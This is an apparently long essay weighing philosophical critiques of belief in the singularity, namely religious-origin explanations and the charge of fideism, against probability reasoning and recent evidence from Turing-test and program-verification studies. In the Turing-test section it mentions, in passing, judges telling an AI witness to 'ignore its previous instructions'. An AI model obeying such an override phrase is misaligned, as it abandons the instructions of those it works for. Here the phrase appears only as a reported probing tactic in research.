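Geraci wrote that beliefs about the singularity result from the apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture, even though nearly all the writers who hold them reject the God of those traditions. Kurzweil supports this explanation by calling his work a "spiritual quest" and writing of the need for a new religion. Geraci also pointed to Japan, where the Shinto tradition attributes spiritual power to manufactured objects as well as natural ones. When Japanese factories first installed robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the buddha-nature, the potential for buddhahood.

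The Japanese examples are good evidence that religion affects how people welcome robots. Showing that it also leads people to believe in the singularity would take different evidence, such as a finding that people raised outside Christianity and Judaism are less persuaded by I. J. Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines. Geraci did not look for such evidence, and he did not need to, because he was not trying to refute anybody. He said that the promises shape public discussion whether or not they are plausible, and he wanted people to debate them openly because they influence which research gets money. Anyone who cites him to show that no singularity is coming is drawing a conclusion he did not draw.

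Some of Chalmers's own recollections fit the comparison. He began thinking about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana. The idea felt like his own, but he thought others had probably influenced him, and he had certainly come across Moravec's *Mind Children*, one of Geraci's main texts. He also recalled being fascinated by the thought that all of human history might converge to a single point, and was a little disappointed that later writers had lost interest in it.

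The last part of Chalmers's article also fits this explanation. He saw four possible futures for humans once AI+ exists: extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration. He preferred integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, probably by leaving their biological brains behind. He also discussed reconstructing a person from records, which Awret describes as a virtual resurrection. These ideas offer something like heaven, but Chalmers completes his argument for AI++ many pages earlier and uses none of them in it.

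Two contributors to the symposium traced the singularity's connections to science fiction and theology. Chalmers found these connections fascinating, but replied that very few of the works they discussed are about machines that design better machines. The closest he could find was John Campbell's "The Last Evolution", a 1932 story in which humans under attack by aliens design systems that design ever smarter systems until they can win the war. Stories and scriptures may explain why people are drawn to superhuman minds and endless life, but they explain much less well why anybody believes the third premise, which depends on machines designing better machines.

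### Software immortals

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot's "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?", a chapter in a 2012 Springer volume on the singularity, deals mainly with a narrower claim, that people will live for ever as software. Kurzweil, Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler all make this claim. Tipler identifies God with an "Omega Point", the completion of all finite existence, and holds that it loves us and will therefore give us immortality. Proudfoot regarded this as unjustified anthropomorphism.

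Much of her case is ordinary philosophical argument about identity. Moravec and Kurzweil hold that a person is a pattern, so anything with the right pattern is that person. But a computer could run two independent copies of the same pattern, and it seems absurd to call them one person. If each is only a copy, then a single copy would be only a copy too, since the number of others cannot change what it is. Anyone who wants to survive uploading has to answer this objection, whatever their motives.

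Proudfoot then used terror management theory to explain the motives for believing in the Singularity. Psychologists developed the theory to explain how people defend themselves against thoughts of their own death, and one such defence is to believe in something that outlasts the body. If the theory is right, it is unsurprising that people who no longer believe in heaven find a technical substitute appealing. Proudfoot added in a footnote, "Of course, this does not falsify the Singularity hypothesis", and said the same of supernaturalist religion.

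Heylighen, one of the symposium's thorough sceptics, replied in the same volume. He accepted the parallel with religion and found the psychological explanation plausible, but doubted it was needed. He thought it obvious that religion had directly inspired the technological version. He wrote that Tipler had turned out to be a devout Catholic who took doctrine rather literally, and that even a staunch atheist grows up surrounded by the idea of an afterlife.

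Heylighen called the chapter's discussion of identity "analytic nitpicking". He thought personal identity too vague and fluid for the rules of logic to apply. He argued that he was the same man as forty years earlier because his body and personality had continued, whereas a copy made decades after his death would have neither his body nor his surroundings. He conceded that someone who gradually replaced his body parts with circuits might remain the same person. That is close to the procedure in Chalmers' thought experiment, so the two hold similar views on this question.

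Proudfoot and Heylighen thus gave different causes for the same belief, and their explanations can be tested a little. Fear of death explains why people would hope for uploading, but it doesn't explain as well why others expect superintelligent machines to kill everyone, since that prospect offers no comfort. Religious inheritance can explain that expectation too, because apocalyptic texts contain plenty of destruction. But an explanation that fits believers in paradise and believers in extinction equally well would fit almost any dramatic prediction, including a correct one.

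### When an origin counts against a belief

The standard objection to all such explanations is that they commit the genetic fallacy, which is treating the origin of a belief as proof that it is false. A frightened person may be right that there is a burglar downstairs. But the objection goes too far if it means that origins never matter. People often believe things because others do, and then it is important to know whether those others would have believed the same thing even if it were false.

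Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a singularity, then learns that an expert expects one. Suppose also that such experts expect a singularity 80 per cent of the time when one is coming and 20 per cent of the time when it is not. The expert's belief is then four times as likely if a singularity is coming, and the reader should raise the estimate to 50 per cent. But if the expert's fear of death would have produced the belief 80 per cent of the time in either case, the belief is not evidence of a singularity, and the reader's estimate should stay at 20 per cent.

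However, the reader should not go below 20 per cent, because learning that a witness is unreliable removes the support their testimony gave but provides no evidence against the claim. If only some of the witnesses are unreliable, some of that support remains. For example, if fear governs half of these experts and the others respond to evidence as before, learning that a randomly chosen expert expects a singularity should still move the reader from 20 per cent to about 29.

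In his 2015 essay, Dennett wrote that the singularity has the earmarks of an urban legend. He pointed to its having enough scientific plausibility to sound possible, a "deliciously shudder-inducing punch line" about robots in charge, and famous believers who make it harder to dismiss. A story with these qualities would spread by repetition whether or not it was true, so its popularity is little evidence that it is true. This is a fair warning to anyone impressed by how many people talk about the singularity, or by the names of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, two of the "illustrious converts" on Dennett's list. It is less useful against Chalmers, the third name on the list, because he had published his reasons.

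A reader can check published premises without trusting whoever wrote them. Chalmers describes a discussion in Berkeley where a teacher in the audience rewrote Good's argument without needing a theory of why Chalmers believed its conclusion. In the teacher's version, a superteacher surpasses every existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers thought this was one of the most interesting responses he had met. It raises the questions of why the reasoning looks doubtful for teachers and whether the same doubt applies to machines. One answer is that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, which is a doubt about the proportionality thesis.

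Even where a religious motive seems most likely, the argument still has to be answered on its merits. Tipler's contribution to the symposium argued that the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable, because the universe must end in a collapse that only artificial intelligence could survive and steer. Tipler's Catholicism, which Heylighen remarked on, may well explain why he wanted this to be true. Chalmers ignored the motive and raised two objections that apply whatever Tipler's religion. He said that most physicists would question several of the physical claims, including the claim that the universe must collapse, and that a machine of human intelligence or less might be able to steer it.

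Even when an argument's premises are published, readers may still have to trust the author on some of them. Chalmers supports the claim that people will emulate the brain before long with his own estimate. He thinks that by the end of this century people will probably be able to simulate individual cells and their connections. Another century should cover whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall organisation, and a third would allow for the body and its environment. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and says they are not science. A reader who knows no neuroscience has to take them partly on his word, so any wish of his to be uploaded would be a reason to discount them.

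The same test applies to sceptics. Chalmers guessed that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off, and his guess also explains an attitude by its origins. If he was right, academics' long silence was weak evidence against a singularity, because those who were put off would have kept quiet even if the argument was good.

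## The charge that belief in the singularity is fideism

Geraci and Proudfoot compared the singularity with religion by examining where the belief comes from. Selmer Bringsjord, an AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and two coauthors based their comparison on whether the belief is justified. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello, 2012), a chapter in the same Springer volume as Proudfoot's, concluded that the belief lacks adequate support and that people who expect a singularity are therefore fideists. This kind of charge is more useful than an argument about the belief's origins, because anyone can test it by looking at the reasons believers give.

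The three authors wrote that their conclusion "in no way implies" that the prediction of a singularity is false. They had friends who held religious beliefs without evidence, and did not infer that these friends were wrong.

### The parallel with miracles

The argument concerns events that Bringsjord and his coauthors describe as weighty, unseen and temporally removed. An event is weighty if rational people would change their beliefs and behaviour a good deal on learning that it was coming. It is unseen if it involves beings that nobody has seen yet. It is temporally removed if it lies outside the recent past and the immediate future. Their examples of temporally removed events include the First World War, the death of Hitler, and a future earthquake that drops a large part of California into the Pacific.

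The examples with all three properties come from the Christian creeds, above all the Resurrection and the virgin birth. These miracles matter enormously to believers, they happened long ago if they happened at all, and nobody alive saw them. A singularity is similar. Machines vastly more intelligent than people do not exist yet, their arrival would be a profound event, and some people who expect them are already thinking about how to prepare. The authors mention Chalmers as a level-headed example.

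The parallel is only structural. The authors wrote that they were "in no way saying" that the singularity is supernatural, and they did not treat all religious belief as fideism. They credited William Paley, the eighteenth-century clergyman, with a rationalist argument for miracles, and the philosopher Richard Swinburne with a case that the existence of God is more probable than not. In their view, a Christian who reasons as Swinburne does has a better basis for belief than someone who expects a singularity.

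### The scale and the three standards

To measure how much support a belief has, the authors borrowed a scale from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, whose *Theory of Knowledge* ranks claims by how reasonable it is to accept them. Their version has nine levels, with four above and four below a middle level of counterbalanced claims, which a perfectly rational person would bet neither for nor against.

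They then defined three views about what a person needs to believe in a weighty, unseen event that is distant in time. Rationalism requires a formally valid deductive argument in which every premise is at least probable. Empiricism requires the believer to have directly perceived the being or event, though it also allows deductions from what the believer perceived. Fideism holds that one ought to believe the claim despite having little or no evidence, meaning that every argument for it has at least one premise that is counterbalanced or worse.

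Rationalism comes in strong, moderate and weak forms, which differ in the premises they allow. The table sets these views beside the scale.

| Level | Example | View that allows premises as weak as this |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 = 1 | Strong rationalism |
| Evident | There is a cup in front of you, when you can see it | Moderate rationalism |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The guilt of someone whom a jury rightly convicts of murder | None of the forms they define |
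| Probable | A suspect probably did it, but the case is too weak to convict | Weak rationalism |
| Counterbalanced | A claim on which a rational person is agnostic | The most timid fideism |
| Four negative levels, down to certainly false | Abraham had a duty to kill Isaac and a duty not to | The bravest fideism |

The authors hold the strong form of rationalism, which is very demanding. The First World War was weighty, it is on their own list of temporally removed events, and hardly anyone alive saw it. Nobody can prove from certain premises that it happened, so strong rationalism seems to forbid believing that it did. The charge of fideism does not depend on the strong form, because the authors also test belief in the singularity against the weak form.

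### The argument by elimination

"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" took Good's reasoning, as Chalmers had restated it, to be the main serious basis for expecting a singularity. It accepted that the argument is valid, but concluded that its premises do not reach any of the levels on the scale that rationalism accepts.

They first asked whether the first premise is certain. They imagined that human minds can compute things that no standard computer can, while the machines people build, and the process of building them, stay within the standard limits. In that case AI never reaches human level. The story is consistent, so the first premise does not follow from logic and mathematics alone, and they concluded that it is not certain. They were obviously right about that, but their test is too strict for their own scale. "I exist" does not follow from logic and mathematics either, and they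 had listed it among the truths that are presumably certain.

They used the same story to argue that none of the three premises is evident or beyond reasonable doubt, since a reasonable person might think that human minds do work this way. The strength of this argument against the first premise depends on how seriously one takes the idea, but it fails against the other two regardless. The second premise is that if there is AI, there will be AI+. A counterexample would need AI without AI+, which a world that never contains AI cannot provide. The same goes for the third premise.

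"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" also argues that empiricism cannot justify the belief, since nobody can perceive a machine that does not exist. It adds that nobody perceives anything to suggest that human-level AI is coming, and cites how badly the machines of 2012 handled conversation and programming.

That left weak rationalism, which requires only that each premise be probable. The authors agreed that this option was open, though they said they had not seen such humility among people who proclaim superintelligent machines. Their first reason for rejecting it was that AI had made little progress since Aristotle's work on formal reasoning, which they conceded "isn't much of an argument". They also said there was no reason to think that AI could produce AI+. But Chalmers had given one, which is that people can easily improve the methods most likely to produce AI. The authors discussed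 neither this nor the proportionality thesis, perhaps because they thought Good's passage was meant to support the second premise, when Chalmers had used it to support the third.

Their main reason for denying that the premises are probable was that anyone who claims AI+ will probably arrive must know how it would differ from human intelligence. They had searched the literature for an account of the difference and "come up utterly empty". Greater speed was not enough, and they could cite Chalmers, who does not count a machine as more intelligent merely because it is faster. In their view, we would not be much impressed by aliens who played perfect chess by running a known algorithm on very fast hardware. They wanted believers to say which functions AI+ could compute that humans could not.

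However, people often know that one thing will exceed another without knowing what the difference consists of. A coach can predict that next year's team will probably be faster without a theory of how muscles work. Because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, he needs only a way to recognise AI+ from what it does.

In a short reply that follows the chapter, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine a machine that passes Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and then to imagine it running much faster. He had called this "weak superhumanity" because he expected superhuman intelligence to involve a lot more than speed.

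A machine that thinks like a good scientist at a hundred times the speed would do a year's work in less than four days. Those who make the fideism charge would presumably reply that such a machine is only a fast processor. Whether or not its speed counts as greater intelligence, Vinge has said what the difference would be, and people could check whether a machine had achieved it.

### A shorter deadline and no exceptions

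Bringsjord and his coauthors attacked a slightly different claim from the one Chalmers defended. They defined the singularity claim as the prediction that vastly superhuman machines will arrive in the near future, meaning in less than a century. They called this allowance "hyper-charitable", and it is generous compared with Good's date of 2000 or the date of 2021 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave in 1996. They noticed that Chalmers spoke of centuries, but set that range aside as too long for a claim about the foreseeable future.

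"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" also omits the words "absent defeaters" from Chalmers' three premises, which changes what a believer has to defend. If a nuclear war in 2060 permanently ended computer manufacturing, the paper's version of the first premise would be false, but Chalmers' version could still be true. So a person could accept every premise Chalmers wrote and still think the paper's version improbable because wars and bans are likely.

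Some people did make the bolder claim that a singularity would come within a century, and it was reasonable to criticise them for it. But that criticism does not automatically apply to belief in a singularity within three centuries.

### The same test applied to an earthquake

Much of the elimination would work equally well against any forecast, including one of an earthquake, which the paper uses as an example. The Nankai Trough, off Japan's Pacific coast, produces earthquakes of magnitude 8 to 9. According to Science Japan, they generally occur every 100 to 150 years, and the last was about 80 years ago.

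Jiji Press' *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025) reports that a government committee put the probability of another Nankai Trough megaquake within 30 years at 60 to 94.5 per cent or higher. Its previous estimate was around 80 per cent. The committee widened the range because some old measurements of ground uplift were unreliable and because strain between the plates does not build up at a constant rate. Asia Business Daily's *Should We Cancel Trips to Japan?* explains that the committee also took the unusual step of publishing a second estimate, 20 to 50 per cent.

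Suppose a resident of that coast believes that such an earthquake will happen within a century. If the risk stays constant, the lowest estimate, 20 per cent in 30 years, gives about a 52 per cent chance of at least one in 100 years, because the chance of none is 0.8 raised to the power of 100/30, or about 0.48. The estimate of 60 per cent in 30 years gives about 95 per cent. The usual interval between such earthquakes also suggests a high probability, because a century from now about 180 years will have passed since the last one.

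The resident's belief fails most of the authors' tests. It is not certain, because a century without an earthquake involves no contradiction. It is not evident, and it fails the empiricist standard, because nobody has perceived the earthquake. At 52 per cent it is not beyond reasonable doubt. But it is probable, so the resident is a weak rationalist, and it would be absurd to call strengthening a house on this basis a leap of faith. The tests of certainty, perception and reasonable doubt therefore cannot distinguish belief in a singularity from belief in the earthquake, and the authors' charge depends entirely on how probable the premises are.

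The labels also give odd results if the resident expects the earthquake within 30 years. The belief is probable on the committee's higher figure, but on the lower one it is counterbalanced at best, and fideistic if the resident has no better argument. Which figure is better is a technical question about earthquakes, and the answer does not change how the resident came to the belief or what the resident thinks about faith and evidence.

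Seismologists have a record of earlier earthquakes in the same place, but no such record exists for intelligence explosions. This is a good reason to be unsure of any probability people assign to a singularity, but it does not show that the probability is low.

### Three probable premises

The paper mentions the principle that an argument is only as strong as its weakest link, and weak rationalism is similar in that it checks the premises one at a time. But uncertainty accumulates along a chain of premises, so the conclusion may not be probable even if every premise is. The conclusion is true only if AI arrives, AI+ follows, and AI++ follows that.

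The second and third premises are conditional, so their probabilities can be multiplied by that of the first. The table shows three cases. The last column applies the chapter's definitions and assumes that the believer has no other argument.

| First premise | Second premise | Third premise | Weakest premise | Conclusion | Believer's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.22 | Weak rationalist |
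| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.51 | Weak rationalist |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.45 | Fideist |

In the first case, a person satisfies weak rationalism while believing a conclusion that has only slightly more than a one-in-five chance of being true. In the third case, one premise is only as likely as not, which makes the believer a fideist, yet the conclusion is twice as probable as in the first. Judging these two arguments by their least probable premise therefore ranks them in the wrong order.

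The authors tried to show that the premises are not probable, but they didn't need to. A critic can grant each of the three premises a probability of 60 per cent and still say that a singularity probably won't happen. The premises must average about 80 per cent for the conclusion to be more likely than not. Someone who believes in the singularity just because each premise seems fairly plausible has made a mistake about probability, which has nothing to do with faith.

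The definition of fideism requires every argument for the claim to have a weak premise, but the paper examines only one argument. The others matter because separate arguments can add up. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that brain emulation will produce AI within the period and a separate 40 per cent chance that machine learning will. Neither is probable by itself, but if the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6), or 64 per cent. Chalmers noted in his 2012 reply that one sound argument for the first premise is enough. When the arguments are uncertain, having several can also strengthen the case.

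### Belief and credence

All three views are about belief, which a person either has or lacks, whereas credence comes in degrees. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain does not believe it will rain, but may sensibly take an umbrella.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm*, Chisholm thought a person could accept a claim, deny it or withhold judgement. He considered the claim that the Pope will be in Rome on a particular day five years from now. Accepting this is more reasonable than denying it, because popes are usually in Rome. But withholding judgement is more reasonable still, because something could take him elsewhere.

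For Chisholm, a claim is beyond reasonable doubt when accepting it is more reasonable than withholding judgement. This differs from the courtroom standard, though the authors treated the two as roughly the same. When a claim falls short of Chisholm's standard, withholding judgement is at least as reasonable as believing it, and in a case like the Pope's it is more reasonable. In such cases his standard is stricter than weak rationalism, which requires only probable premises, so it gives the authors a better objection to confident believers than the one they made. That objection doesn't apply to someone who only says how likely a claim is.

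In 2010 Chalmers put his credence in human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half" and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. That estimate concerns the first premise, and its date falls within the one-century limit used in the fideism charge. He gave no figures for the other two premises. If "somewhere over one-half" means 0.6, he would need credences of more than about 0.91 in each of the others to think AI++ more likely than not by 2100, and he allowed decades for each of those steps. Nothing in his article commits him to those credences. He claimed a prima facie case for his actual conclusion, which covers a longer span and makes an exception for defeaters.

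The humility the authors had not seen was in an article they cited. Their criticism applies better to Good, who wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine, and to people who confidently named a year.

Treating belief as a matter of degree also weakens an old defence of faith. In "The Will to Believe", the philosopher William James argued that a person may believe without proof when the choice is momentous, cannot be put off and cannot be settled by evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism* gives the objection that such choices look less stark if belief comes in degrees. Someone who gives a singularity a 10 per cent chance does not have to choose between believing in it and ignoring it. Chalmers' case for having a hundred people study the subject needs only a credence of 1 per cent, which a person can hold without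 faith.

### Whether weak evidence makes someone a fideist

Even if the authors are right that the premises are improbable, it does not follow that believers are fideists. In a forum thread, *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a commenter objected that a fideist thinks evidence is unnecessary, whereas most believers in the singularity think they need evidence and have it. The commenter added that if their evidence is poor, "the worst they can be is wrong".

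This objection succeeds on the paper's own definitions. Rationalism, empiricism and fideism are views about what people ought to have before they believe something. A rationalist can accept a bad premise and remain a rationalist, just as a student can make an error in a proof and still believe that theorems need proofs. Inferring that people are fideists because their argument fails the rationalist standard overlooks those who accept the standard but fall short of it.

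Defenders of the charge could answer that "fideism" describes how people hold the belief, whatever they say about it. Some people do offer arguments for things they would believe anyway. But to show that believers in the singularity do this, one would have to show that better counterarguments would not change their minds, and finding a weak premise does not show that. Defenders of the charge would be back to explaining the belief by its causes, as Proudfoot did.

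The definition of fideism in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* also became broader. In 2011, a blog connected with the Springer volume published an abstract by Bringsjord and Bringsjord that defined fideism as the view that one ought to believe despite having no evidence, or even because of hard evidence to the contrary. Good and Chalmers plainly don't fit that definition. The 2012 chapter changed "no evidence" to "little or no evidence", which covers many more people and makes the accusation much milder. The tone changed as well. The abstract had ended by saying that the belief should not be taken seriously unless people welcomed it as a religious view "of the lowest order".

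Philosophers have long used the word "fideism" loosely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinkers seldom apply it to themselves, and it serves mainly as a term of abuse. The authors name Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician and religious writer, among the believers who thought fideism irrational. The encyclopedia lists him among the four philosophers most commonly called fideists, though it doubts that the label fits.

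Another commenter in the thread suggested, more simply, that if the Bringsjords thought their reasons made a singularity improbable, they should just give the arguments against it. They did something close to this when they argued that the premises are not probable. That part of the chapter deserves an answer whether or not anyone accepts the word "fideist".

### Planning without believing

Vinge accepted that the singularity is weighty, unseen and, until it happens, distant in time, but he rejected the standards behind the charge. He thought pure rationalism was of little use outside mathematics. Scientists try to combine reasoning with experiments that disprove as much as possible as quickly as possible, but people discussing future technology can rarely do that. He recommended that they consider various scenarios, identify the risks, symptoms and benchmarks that would show one was coming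 about, and change their plans as those signs appear.

Vinge's opening remark is a little unfair, since weak rationalism admits premises that are only probable, and the chapter's argument relies on that form. But his method does avoid the charge of fideism. A planner who prepares for a singularity in one scenario and a long stagnation in another cannot believe that both will happen, but needs some credence in each and a willingness to change it. The chapter contributes to this kind of planning by proposing a benchmark, a machine that can write a program for any simple function when given its mathematical definition. Vinge found the proposal interesting and thought that computers of the time could probably match people at it.

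He also conceded, unnecessarily, that some of the players in this kind of planning may be somewhat fideistic, adding "That's fine." He argued that without some fideism in entrepreneurs there would be fewer failures, but the world would lose or postpone many wonderful innovations. This may be psychologically true, because people who are sure of success probably work harder. But an entrepreneur with a one in ten chance of a fiftyfold return has a good reason to go ahead even while believing that the venture will probably fail.

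## Is human-level AI probable? The evidence offered in 2012 and since

Bringsjord and his coauthors based part of their case on what computers could not yet do in 2012. This evidence concerns the first premise, that there will be human-level AI, and readers can check it against what computers do now.

### What they observed

In their chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, the three asked what people perceive that gives them a reason to expect human-level machine intelligence, and answered "Nothing." They wrote that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery of any computing machine with designs on natural-language communication".

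They then turned to programming, which ought to suit computers better than conversation does. They said that no machine could take the standard mathematical specification of an arbitrary number-theoretic function (one that assigns a natural number to every natural number) and produce a program that computes it, even for functions as simple as those in introductory programming classes. A page later, counting AI's progress from Aristotle, they added that machines could not solve programming problems "at the level of a mediocre novice", despite hardware that moves information far faster than the brain does.

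They were right to concede that this last argument was weak. Counting from Aristotle makes progress look very slow, but engineers have had electronic computers only since the 1940s. The comparison of speeds also ignores that billions of neurons work at the same time.

In their 2011 abstract, Bringsjord and Bringsjord had gone further, treating the toddler as a fact that counts "not in favor of S, but against it", where S is the claim that a singularity will come within a century. But if failing a test counts against a claim, passing it must count in its favour, because a person's credence before the test is the average of their credences after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is.

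A pass and a failure need not change someone's credence by the same amount. Suppose someone in 2012 gave a 50 per cent chance to human-level AI within three centuries, and thought machines had a 30 per cent chance of passing these tests by 2026 if it was coming in that time and a 10 per cent chance if it was not. A failure should then lower their credence only to 44 per cent, because they expected machines to fail by that date in either case. A pass should raise it to 75 per cent.

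A sceptic can dispute the 10 per cent. Chess programs beat every human player without bringing general intelligence much closer, and the same may prove true of programs that converse and write code. If the figure is 25 per cent, a pass raises the credence only to about 55 per cent.

### Conversation

The authors said Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that machines would match people linguistically by 2000 had fallen "completely flat". They did not rule out machines passing Turing's test, and in a footnote they recalled that one of them had conceded in 1992 that machines would do so, without saying when.

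Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. A judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at once for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. A machine that nobody can tell from a human would win half of these games. Jones and Bergen gave some of the language models only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, and told others to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. As a control they included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They later repeated the experiment with 15-minute games and a newer model.

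| System | Instructions | Game length | Judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
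| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 15 minutes | 17% |

ELIZA's low scores show that the judges were not just guessing. GPT-4.5 with a persona did significantly better than the real people it competed against.

The dependence on the persona is a limitation. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models may lack the ability to "figure out what it would take to appear human-like". The judges' questions were also fairly easy, with small talk in 61 per cent of games and tests of knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Judges who typed nonsense, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, identified the machine more often. Jones and Bergen concluded that the test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence.

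*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested whether judges could detect a model in Finnish, a small language in which machines might be expected to do worse. The researchers preregistered the prediction that judges would do better than chance, but the judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. Although the sample is too small to rule out a modest advantage for Finnish judges, a machine that a toddler could outperform would not have produced this result.

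Toddlers learn to talk from far fewer words than machines do, so a defender of the 2012 claim could say they are still more impressive. That is a fair point about learning, but the claim was about communication, and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. Turing's forecast was about 25 years too early, which should worry anyone who names a year for the singularity, though not someone who allows centuries.

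### The programming test as worded

The word "arbitrary" makes the programming test impossible for people as well as machines, because some functions have a short mathematical specification but no program can compute them. Number all possible programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let *h*(*n*) be 1 if program *n* eventually stops when given its own number as input, and 0 if it runs for ever.

Suppose some program computed *h*. A programmer could then use it to write another program, D, that takes a number *n*, runs for ever if *h*(*n*) is 1 and stops if *h*(*n*) is 0. D is also on the list, with some number *d*. If D stops when given *d*, then *h*(*d*) is 1, so D runs for ever. If D runs for ever when given *d*, then *h*(*d*) is 0, so D stops. Both cases are contradictory, so no program computes *h*. The test requires a program, so even a mind with the super-Turing powers that the authors think people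 may have would fail it here.

Restricting the test to functions that do have programs is not enough either. For each number *k*, the function that returns *h*(*k*) for every input is always 0 or always 1, so a one-line program computes it. But a machine that could pick the right one-line program for every *k* would be computing *h*, which is impossible. So no general method turns every specification of a computable function into a correct program.

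People get stuck on such specifications too. One example is the function that is always 1 if Fermat's last theorem is true and always 0 if it is false. Before Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, any programmer could have written one program that always outputs 1 and another that always outputs 0, but nobody could have proved which was correct.

The paper's own phrase about introductory classes provides a fair test, which is to give a machine the specifications for a large sample of simple functions and count how many correct programs it writes. Vinge thought this feasible in 2012 but did not name a system that could do it.

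### Programs from specifications

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, came close to running that test. They gave language models formal specifications and asked for a program along with a proof that it meets the specification. Software then checked the proof. One task was to write a program that adds two binary numbers. The specification requires only that the output be a string of zeros and ones whose value equals the sum of the inputs, so the model has to work out how to carry digits.

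The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language whose checker fills in many steps of a proof automatically. They managed 44 per cent in Verus, a similar tool for the language Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean, where the model has to construct much more of the proof itself. These rates partly reflect the difficulty of the proofs, which the 2012 test did not ask for. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6 per cent of the tasks in VERINA, a set of 189 Lean problems, but succeeded with the proofs for only 4.9 per cent, though few students in an introductory class would have managed those proofs either.

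Newer systems do much better on proofs. In *P³* (2026), agents running on Gemini 3 Pro received VERINA's formal specifications and wrote both a program and its proof for up to 72 per cent of the tasks. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested three agents on CLEVER, a set of 161 problems adapted from a well-known collection of short Python exercises. The best agent wrote programs with proofs for 92.3 per cent of the sound specifications.

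Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 specifications, all written by people, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. The 2012 test assumes a correct specification, but writing one turns out to be a large part of the difficulty. The best agent wrote specifications that counted as valid for 98.8 per cent of the problems, but that figure is less reliable because the agents themselves judged validity and the researchers only checked those judgements for mistakes.

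| Tasks | Starting point | What the system wrote | Published | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding benchmark, Dafny | Formal specification | Program and proof | September 2025 | 82% |
| Vericoding benchmark, Verus | Formal specification | Program and proof | September 2025 | 44% |
| Vericoding benchmark, Lean | Formal specification | Program and proof | September 2025 | 27% |
| CLEVER, sound specifications only | Formal specification | Program and proof | May 2026 | Up to 92.3% |
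| VERINA | Formal specification | Program and proof | August 2026 | Up to 72% with Gemini 3 Pro |
| VERINA | Statement about an existing program | Proof or refutation | October 2026 | 100% |

The last row comes from *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026). Their system proved or refuted given statements and did not write the programs, so this is not a result on the 2012 test. But to build a harder set of problems, they also had an agent write Rust solutions to 2,356 exercises from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. For 2,045 of the exercises (87 per cent), the solution passed its tests and could be translated automatically into Lean.

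Models may have memorised the algorithms, since solutions to many of these exercises are on the internet, but memorisation is a poor explanation for new Lean proofs about newly translated programs. On a sample of 2,000 statements about such programs, Ganguly and colleagues' system proved 1,054 within half an hour each. The harder tasks remain difficult, but they are beyond the level of a mediocre novice.

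### Larger programs and mathematics

AI has also done programming work much larger than introductory exercises, which a critic could say are too short to resemble real programming. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had plagued the project. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, estimated that a small team would need a full year to convert its 535,496 lines, but Anthropic's Claude did it in 11 days.

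Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code and two others checked it for faults without seeing the first copy's reasoning. In one case, a reviewer found that the new code would free the same memory twice, even though it compiled.

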